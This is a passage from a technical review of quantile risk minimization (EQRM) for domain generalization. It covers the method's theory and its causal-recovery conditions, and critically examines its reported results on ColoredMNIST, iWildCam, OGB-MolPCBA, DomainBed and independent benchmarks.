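V-REx is EQRM's closest well-known relative, and it too can raise the lowest risks in order to bring them closer to the highest.

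### Why α near 1 equalises risks

The proof for the Gaussian version of EQRM takes only a few lines. Suppose that some available predictor has the same risk, $r$, in every training domain. Its spread is zero, so its estimated quantile is $r$ whatever α is. The predictor that EQRM selects must have an estimate at least as low, so

$$\hat\mu+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma\le r .$$

If losses cannot be negative, this gives $\hat\sigma\le r/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$. The multiplier $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ grows without limit as α approaches 1, so the spread $\hat\sigma$ must shrink to zero. For α above 0.5, the inequality also keeps the mean risk at or below $r$. This holds for every equal-risk predictor the method could have chosen, so EQRM approaches the lowest equal risk available. Eastwood and colleagues prove the same result for the kernel version with its default bandwidth rule.

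However, the multiplier grows very slowly. With $r$ = 0.36, the inequality limits the standard deviation to 0.15 at α = 0.99 and to 0.08 at α = 0.999999. A limit of 0.01 requires a multiplier of 36, which means an α of about $1-e^{-650}$. The actual spread may be much smaller than these limits, but their slow decline shows why experiments that aim for equal risks use such extreme values of α.

Eastwood and colleagues relate α to V-REx's penalty weight by

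$$\beta=\frac{m\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $m$ is the number of training domains. With this β, the two objectives give the same value for one particular predictor, apart from the factor $m$. For the two methods to push that predictor in the same direction, β has to be half as large, because the gradient of $\hat\sigma^2$ is $2\hat\sigma$ times the gradient of $\hat\sigma$. (The paper does not mention this factor.) Either way, no single β matches a given α throughout training, since $\hat\sigma$ changes as the predictor improves.

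*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed the Gaussian objective, minimising the mean of the training risks plus λ times their standard deviation. Eastwood and colleagues do not cite the paper. Xie and colleagues also set λ with a normal quantile, but their choice, $\lambda=\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)/\sqrt m$, makes the objective an approximate upper confidence limit, at level 1 − γ, for the average risk over all domains. In QRM, the limit is instead on the risk in one new domain, and that risk does not become more predictable with more training domains. At 97.5%, Xie and colleagues' rule gives λ = 1.13 for three domains, equivalent to α ≈ 0.82 in Gaussian EQRM. With 100 domains, λ falls to 0.20, equivalent to α ≈ 0.58. QRM made the probability of success in a new domain the goal, and added the kernel version and the theory for both versions.

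### When the lowest equal risk is causal

A predictor can have the same risk in every domain without being causal. In the linear model, for example, a predictor that always outputs 0 has a risk of 3 in every domain. Eastwood and colleagues' Theorem 4.4 gives conditions under which only the causal predictor has the lowest risk among predictors with equal risk across domains.

Three of the conditions are that the outcome is a linear function of observed features plus noise, $Y=\beta^\top X+N$, that the predictors are linear, and that the loss is squared error. The features may depend on one another nonlinearly, which the earlier theorems by Peters and colleagues and Krueger and colleagues do not allow. A fourth condition is that the causal predictor has the same risk in every domain, so the noise in $Y$ must not be larger in some domains than in others.

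The fifth condition concerns how the domains differ. Let $\hat\beta$ be the weights of some other predictor and $x=\beta-\hat\beta$ its error. In domain $e$, its risk exceeds that of the causal predictor by

$$x^\top\mathbb E_e[XX^\top]\,x+2x^\top\mathbb E_e[NX].$$

The first term is the added risk from using the wrong weights. The second can be negative if some features carry information about the noise, as effects of $Y$ do. The condition requires that $x=0$ be the only error for which this excess is the same in all training domains and no greater than zero. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it excludes every other predictor that could match the causal one. More usefully, Eastwood and colleagues list situations in which they show that the condition holds.

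Two domains with different $\sigma_2^2$ are enough in the linear model. The excess contains the term $x_2^2\sigma_2^2$, which is equal in both domains only if $x_2=0$. The remaining term, $x_1^2\sigma_1^2$, is at most zero only if $x_1=0$. Krueger and colleagues' theorem would require six domains for the same model, because it assumes three distinct interventions (changes to the equation that generates a variable) on each feature, each setting the feature to a constant. Peters and colleagues' comparable result needs at least one intervention on every feature.

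Eastwood and colleagues show that interventions are generally needed only on features that are effects of the outcome. The other features have to vary enough for a regression to separate their influences. A developer who knows that age cannot be an effect of an illness, for instance, does not need data from hospitals where something has altered the patients' ages. One intervention is enough if it sets an effect to a new value or shifts it by a constant, but if it rescales the effect, the proof requires two different scalings. These results assume unlimited data within each domain and do not cover neural networks that classify images.

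### When the noise in the outcome varies

The fourth condition is the most likely to fail in practice. Some hospitals treat patients whose illnesses are harder to predict, and even a perfect causal model has a higher risk there. A predictor with equal risk at every hospital must then do worse than necessary at the easier ones or rely on something other than the causes. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method, which cannot distinguish a badly fitted model from noisy data.

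In the linear model, the outcome depends on which of the three noise variances differ between domains. The table applies when those variances vary independently of one another.

| Variances that differ | Lowest equal-risk predictor | Its risk |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_2^2$, with or without $\sigma_1^2$ | $X_1$ (causal) | $\sigma_Y^2$ |
| $\sigma_1^2$ only | a mixture of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $\sigma_Y^2\sigma_2^2/(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_2^2)$ |
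| $\sigma_Y^2$, with or without $\sigma_1^2$ | $X_2$ (anti-causal) | $\sigma_2^2$ |
| $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, with or without $\sigma_1^2$ | none exists | – |

The second row corrects an error in the paper's appendix. When only $\sigma_1^2$ varies, equal risk requires $\beta_1+\beta_2=1$, which leaves a risk of $(1-\beta_2)^2\sigma_Y^2+\beta_2^2\sigma_2^2$. This is a parabola with its minimum at $\beta_2=\sigma_Y^2/(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_2^2)$, strictly between the causal predictor ($\beta_2=0$) and the anti-causal one ($\beta_2=1$). Eastwood and colleagues instead state that the minimum lies at the causal predictor if $\sigma_Y<\sigma_2$ and at the anti-causal one if $\sigma_Y>\sigma_2$, and that every mixture is equally good if $\sigma_Y=\sigma_2$. With $\sigma_Y^2=2$ and $\sigma_2^2=1$, their rule selects the anti-causal predictor, which has a risk of 1, but the mixture with $\beta_2=2/3$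 has a risk of 0.67.

IRM, V-REx and EQRM would not recover the cause here, although the paper also lists this as a case where all three can. The mixture is the best predictor in every domain, and its weights do not depend on $\sigma_1^2$. Using the mixture does not hurt prediction, and the case does not contradict Theorem 4.4, because it does not meet the theorem's fifth condition.

The third row includes an example that Arjovsky and colleagues used to motivate IRM. In their two training domains, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ are both 10 in one and both 20 in the other, while $\sigma_2^2$ is always 1. The causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20, so EQRM with α close to 1 instead selects $X_2$, whose risk is 1 in both domains. Invariant causal prediction also fails, because it requires the errors to have the same distribution in every domain. IRM can still recover the cause, because the best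 weight on $X_1$ is the same in both domains however noisy $Y$ is.

Eastwood and colleagues reply that IRM is better for finding causes, but equal risks are better for stable performance. If $\sigma_Y^2$ rises to 100 in a new domain, the causal predictor's risk rises to 100 while the anti-causal predictor's stays at 1. The reverse happens if $\sigma_2^2$ rises to 100. Arjovsky and colleagues want protection against any such change to $X_2$, including one that sets it to a million. QRM assumes that new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains. If $\sigma_2^2$ was constant across many training domains, it is therefore unlikely to change in a new one, and relying on $X_2$ is reasonable. With only two training domains, $\sigma_2^2$ could easily have been constant by coincidence.

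In the last row, no equal-risk predictor exists, so the results for α close to 1 do not apply to the predictor that EQRM produces.

### ColoredMNIST

ColoredMNIST has become the standard test of whether a neural network can learn to ignore a spurious feature. In the original design, Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each digit as low (0–4) or high (5–9) but deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a digit's shape indicates its label 75% of the time in every domain. Red digits are labelled low 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. A network that relies on colour alone is therefore right with these same frequencies.

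Eastwood and colleagues trained a small network with each method, either from random weights or after some ordinary training (ERM). The table gives average accuracy in the test domain over ten runs.

| Method | Random start | After ERM pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| GroupDRO | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| IRM | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| V-REx | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| EQRM | 53.4% | 71.4% |

Ordinary training on grey images, which have no colour to exploit, reached 72.1%. EQRM and V-REx both came within one percentage point of that, and differed from each other by less than the variation between runs. GroupDRO did little better than ERM because colour is useful in both training domains, so using it also lowers the higher of the two training risks.

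EQRM did hardly better than guessing when training started from random weights. One likely reason is that a network can equalise its risks without learning anything about shape, for example by giving every image a 50% chance of being low. When Xie and colleagues trained networks only to equalise their training risks, not to make them small, the networks ignored shape and used colour in opposite ways at different stages of training. Pretraining presumably helps because the network learns something about shape before the penalty stops it from using colour.

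Interpreted as a success rate, even the lowest α in this experiment, $1-e^{-100}$, would allow one failure in about 10⁴³ domains, a claim that two observed risks cannot support. The two training domains also provide no information about how often the association with colour reverses. In the Gaussian formula, the five values of α correspond to weights of about 14 to 45 on the standard deviation. For two domains, that means minimising the average risk plus 10 to 32 times the difference between the two risks. MM-REx, an earlier variant of V-REx, has exactly the same form with two domains. In Krueger and colleagues' own ColoredMNIST experiment, MM-REx reached 66.1%, against 68.7% for V-REx.

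The training domains also give no reason to choose such a high α. In Eastwood and colleagues' results, α = 0.5 gave the lowest worst-case risk over the two training domains, and higher values sacrificed training performance for consistency. They could tell this was worthwhile only because they chose the settings with data from the test domain. Krueger and colleagues also ran DomainBed's version of the task, choosing settings using only the training domains. Average accuracy across the test domains was 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx, so seeking invariance no longer gave an advantage. EQRM can make a network ignore colour, but on this task a developer has to know in advance that colour is the problem.

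## Tests on real data and what they show about robustness

ColoredMNIST has a single test domain, so Eastwood and colleagues used datasets with many test domains to measure how often a predictor succeeds in new ones. EQRM had clearly lower risks than ERM on wildlife photographs, but the two were nearly equal on molecules. On the standard benchmarks, EQRM scored about as well as the better existing methods.

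### Reporting quantiles instead of an average

Researchers usually rank domain-generalization methods by their average accuracy over the test domains. Eastwood and colleagues propose computing a trained predictor's risk in every test domain and reporting several quantiles of those risks. This works with any training method, but it requires many test domains, because with only four, the 0.9-quantile is the highest risk.

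They also use the proposal to dispute a discouraging result from 2020, when Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, found that carefully tuned ERM matched the specialised methods on average accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues reply that the specialised methods probably had made progress, but that it was "invisible through the lens of average performance". If they are right, these methods should perform much like ERM on average and better in the hardest domains.

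### Camera traps

The iWildCam photographs are part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts between domains. The table gives each method's mean risk and risk quantiles over the 48 test traps, with the lowest value in each row in bold. The number after EQRM is the α used in training. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's internal features.

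| Risk | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL | EQRM 0.25 | EQRM 0.5 | EQRM 0.75 | EQRM 0.9 | EQRM 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.31 | 1.53 | 1.73 | 1.27 | 2.03 | 1.11 | 1.05 | **0.98** | 0.99 |
| 0.25-quantile | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.24 | **0.21** | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 0.5-quantile | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.65 | 0.73 | 2.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 | **0.63** | 0.64 |
| 0.75-quantile | 2.25 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.12 | 3.01 | 1.71 | 1.50 | **1.26** | 1.30 |
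| 0.9-quantile | 2.73 | 2.36 | 3.36 | 2.66 | 3.48 | 2.15 | 2.35 | **1.81** | 2.00 |
| 0.99-quantile | 4.99 | 6.95 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 5.03 | 4.04 | 4.88 | 4.11 | **3.44** |
| Highest | 5.25 | 7.46 | 5.54 | 4.98 | 5.26 | 4.11 | 5.45 | 4.48 | **3.55** |

These are EQRM's best results. At α = 0.9, it cut the 0.9-quantile by a third compared with ERM, and at α = 0.99 it cut the 0.99-quantile by almost as much. GroupDRO, which trains for the worst group, had a higher risk than ERM in its worst test trap.

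Training at a given α did not always give the lowest risk at the matching quantile. Eastwood and colleagues write that EQRM tends to optimise the quantile it was trained for, and this is true at 0.9 and 0.99. However, α = 0.9 also gave the lowest 0.5- and 0.75-quantiles, and α = 0.75 gave the lowest 0.25-quantile. The model trained at α = 0.25 did worse than ERM even at its own quantile, and its median risk was more than three times ERM's. One likely reason is that below α = 0.5 the smoothed estimate tends to reward variation between domains. For example, the Gaussian version multiplies the standard deviation by −0.67 at α = 0.25.

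The table only weakly supports the idea that averages had obscured progress. The mean already shows EQRM's advantage over ERM, and CORAL is close to ERM throughout. IRM fits the claim best, since its mean is higher than ERM's while its 0.75- and 0.9-quantiles are lower, but its two highest quantiles are much worse. The DomainBed datasets, on which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz based their finding, have too few domains to test the claim.

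Forty-eight traps are also few for estimating a tail, and the published quantiles have no error bars. If the traps are independent draws, the true 0.9-quantile lies between the tenth-highest and second-highest observed risks with about 94% confidence (this calculation is not in the paper). That range lies within 2.25 to 4.99 for ERM and within 1.26 to 4.11 for EQRM at α = 0.9. The ranges overlap, but both predictors were tested on the same traps, so comparing them trap by trap could be much more precise.

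Some of the improvement could also come from extra training instead of the quantile objective. Every EQRM model started from a network that had already completed ERM training, then trained further with a separately chosen learning rate. A fairer baseline would continue ERM from the same network for just as long.

### Lower risk without higher accuracy

At α = 0.99, EQRM's mean risk was about a quarter lower than ERM's, but its mean accuracy on the test traps was about the same, at 71.3% against 71.5%. If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, this can happen when a model becomes less confident in its mistakes. For example, raising the true species' probability from 0.001 to 0.05 lowers the loss on a photograph from 6.9 to 3.0, even if the model's top prediction is still wrong.

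This matters to a biologist who uses the model's confidence to decide which photographs to send to a human expert, but not to someone who uses only the model's top answer. A developer might also get part of the benefit more easily by making the ERM model's probabilities less extreme after training.

EQRM was most accurate at α = 0.5, with 73.5%. The same model had the highest macro F1 score, 33.8 against 30.6 for ERM. (F1 combines false identifications with missed ones, and the macro version gives every species equal weight.) Training for the median therefore did best on both standard measures, which do not show the advantage of a high α seen in the risk quantiles.

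Eastwood and colleagues also report that ERM's accuracy fell by 5.5 points between familiar and new traps, while EQRM's fell by only 2.38 points on average. That average includes the α = 0.25 model, whose accuracy rose from a very poor 54.3% to 58.3%. Without it, EQRM's average fall is about 4.0 points. IRM and GroupDRO also did better in new traps than in familiar ones but were less accurate than ERM in both, so a small fall doesn't show that a model is good.

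### Does α match the success rate?

None of these comparisons tests whether a predictor trained at α = 0.9 works with probability 0.9. A direct test would take the quantile $q$ that EQRM estimates from the training traps and count how many of the 48 test traps have a risk of at most $q$. If α were accurate, the expected count would be about 43, and a count of 38 or lower would occur less than 2% of the time. The published tables give the test risks but not $q$, so readers cannot run this test.

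There are reasons to expect a shortfall. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that EQRM may have lower mean risk because test domains in WILDS tend to be harder than training domains. If so, the test traps are not drawn from the training distribution, and α can't be read as a success rate on this dataset. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), a theoretical analysis, calls it "questionable" to use the distribution of training risks in place of the test one. Its alternative also treats the training domains and the learned predictor as random, to account for the gap between training and test performance.

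That gap can exist even when all the traps come from one distribution. A large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its risk is close to zero at every training trap. The estimated quantile is then also close to zero for any α, while the risk at new traps may be high. Measuring risk at the training traps on photographs held back from training would remove part of the problem, but the network would still have learned from those traps.

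### Molecules and the noise in small domains

OGB-MolPCBA has 43,793 test domains, enough to estimate even the 0.99-quantile precisely if the risk in each were known. ERM and EQRM performed almost equally on this dataset. EQRM with α = 0.99 had a higher mean risk than ERM (0.053 against 0.051) but a lower 0.9-quantile (0.11 against 0.13) and 0.99-quantile (0.46 against 0.49). On mean precision, the standard measure for the dataset, ERM scored 27.3 and the EQRM models scored between 27.1 and 27.4.

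The only large difference is in the worst domain, where the risk was 16.04 for ERM and 7.16 for EQRM at α = 0.99. Eastwood and colleagues emphasize that large values of α reduced this risk by more than half, but at α = 0.9 it was still 10.81. The domains contain 3.6 molecules on average, so one badly predicted molecule can produce a risk this high.

Observed risk quantiles can be misleading when domains are small, as an invented example shows. Suppose a predictor's loss is 5 on one molecule in a hundred and 0 on the rest, in every domain. Its true risk is then 0.05 in every domain, so every quantile of risk across domains is also 0.05. With four molecules per domain, however, about 4% of domains contain at least one high-loss molecule and have an observed risk of 1.25 or more. The observed 0.99-quantile is therefore 1.25, 25 times the true one. Among 43,793 domains, about 26 would contain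 two high-loss molecules and have an observed risk of 2.5.

Adding more domains does not fix this, because the result for each one is also noisy. An evaluator needs more samples per domain, or a statistical model that separates real differences between domains from chance. Otherwise the quantiles reflect which molecules happened to be sampled as much as how difficult the domains are. The real differences on OGB-MolPCBA could be larger or smaller than those in the table.

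### Errors in the published molecule table

ERM is also the only baseline with usable quantiles on this dataset. The rows for IRM and GroupDRO repeat their iWildCam quantiles exactly. IRM's mean, 0.073, is below its minimum, 0.098, which is impossible. CORAL's quantiles differ from its iWildCam ones but cannot be right either, because they imply a mean of at least 0.53 and the table gives 0.055.

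The same errors appear in the conference version of Eastwood and colleagues' paper, the version with full appendices, and the chapter on QRM in Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). They do not affect the comparison between ERM and EQRM. The separate results for mean precision suggest that IRM (15.5) and GroupDRO (22.3) really were worse than ERM here, but they do not show how these methods performed in the hardest domains.

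### DomainBed

For DomainBed, Eastwood and colleagues returned to average accuracy. They trained on all but one domain of a dataset, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each domain. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table gives averages over five datasets, with settings chosen using data from either the training domains or the test domain. SagNet is another method designed for new domains.

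| Method | Average accuracy, training-domain selection | Average accuracy, test-domain selection | Worst-domain accuracy, training-domain selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 65.0% | 48.8% |
| EQRM | 64.1% | 65.1% | 50.4% |
| SagNet | 64.2% | 65.0% | 50.5% |
| CORAL | 64.6% | 65.6% | 50.5% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, averages the lowest accuracy in each of the five datasets. EQRM's lead over ERM is twice as large there as in the ordinary average, which fits its aim of protecting against bad domains. But CORAL and SagNet do equally well, so the gain is not unique to the quantile objective. The figures also come from a separately trained model for each left-out domain, so they do not describe the risk distribution of any one predictor.

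These results do not support the abstract's claim that EQRM "outperforms state-of-the-art baselines" on datasets from DomainBed, except on PACS, where it had the highest average. SagNet's score appears only in the appendix, which also lists an average of 63.3% for MMD, although MMD's five scores average 58.8%. On DomainNet, the dataset with six domains, EQRM reached 41.0%. *Fishr* (2021), which appeared a year earlier, lists 41.7% for its own method and 42.7% for another called Fish. Eastwood and colleagues include neither in their comparison.

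Even the 0.8-point lead over ERM is hard to interpret. EQRM began with roughly 300 to 3,000 steps of ordinary training, then continued with a separately tuned learning rate. The baseline scores came from DomainBed's existing tables, so it is unclear how much ERM would gain from a similar second phase. When the settings were chosen with test-domain data, the lead shrank to 0.1 points.

### Tests by other researchers

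Independent tests have not shown a clear advantage for EQRM. In *Wild-Tab*, Kolesnikov (2023) tested ten methods, including ERM, on numerical tables instead of images. The tasks were predicting the power use of cargo ships, from simulated and from real data, and predicting air temperature. For each method, Kolesnikov tried 20 random settings three times each and chose among them using validation data from shifted domains. The table gives the mean absolute error on the shifted test data, where lower is better.

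| Task | ERM | EQRM |
|---|---|---|
| Ship power, simulated (kW) | 932 ± 16 | 950 ± 12 |
| Ship power, real (kW) | 1,576 ± 133 | 1,627 ± 149 |
| Air temperature (°C) | 1.741 ± 0.008 | 1.761 ± 0.003 |

EQRM was 1% to 3% worse than ERM on all three, although on real ships the difference is well within the variation between runs. No method beat ERM by a significant margin. QRM assumes that test data come from the training distribution, but these test data came from later periods and from different wind conditions or climates. Settings were also hard to choose. On real ships, EQRM had a slightly lower error than ERM on the shifted validation data but a higher error on the test data.

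In *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues compared 28 algorithms on microscope images of tissue. They conclude that no single method suits every problem, but that careful experimental design and stain augmentation can be very effective. Stain augmentation varies the colours of training images to imitate the dyes and procedures of other laboratories, so it uses knowledge about the cause of the shift, which EQRM does not use.

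They also point out that experts can disagree when they label such images, for example about which cells are dividing. This complicates quantile evaluation, because even an excellent model will have a high risk at a hospital with inconsistent labels. A developer would have to check the labels at the hospitals with the highest risk before attributing a bad 0.9-quantile to the model.

*Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2024) compares EQRM with other methods at classifying texts as positive or negative. Across four related datasets, EQRM had an average accuracy of 89.90%, followed by V-REx at 89.71% and GroupDRO at 89.56%. On each method's worst dataset, GroupDRO was the most accurate at 89.20%, followed by EQRM at 88.55% and V-REx at 88.40%. Neither ranking is secure, because there were only four datasets and the differences were below one percentage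 point.

The tabular and sentiment tests compare EQRM with other methods by average error or accuracy, not by quantiles of risk. The measures closest to the proposed quantile evaluation are Singh and colleagues' maximum regret and Schnitzer and colleagues' certificates. Users get a more direct answer from the certificates than from a table of quantiles, because the certificates come with a stated confidence.

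### Large pretrained models

The DomainBed scores are now mainly of historical interest, because developers can start from much more capable models. For iWildCam, Eastwood and colleagues used ResNet-50, a modest image network pretrained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet. Kolesnikov noted in 2023 that CLIP, a larger model trained on images with text, had already significantly improved results on image tasks with shifted data. Tabular data had no comparable pretrained models then, which was one reason for building a separate benchmark.

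Broad pretraining also changes which domains are new to a model. Images from across the web probably include many sketches and cartoons, so sketches are not new to a model pretrained on those images, even if the developer leaves the PACS sketches out of training. A high score may then reflect the pretraining more than how the developer combined the risks of the remaining domains. Private hospital scans or recent photographs from newly installed camera traps would be a better test.

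Developers can still apply EQRM when they adapt a pretrained model to data from several hospitals or camera traps. The results above do not show whether it would help, since a better starting model could shrink the differences in risk that EQRM tries to reduce. Quantile evaluation is easier to carry over because it needs only the finished model's risks in new domains. However, the developer has to know that those domains were absent from the pretraining data, which is difficult when the company that trained the model does not disclose its data.
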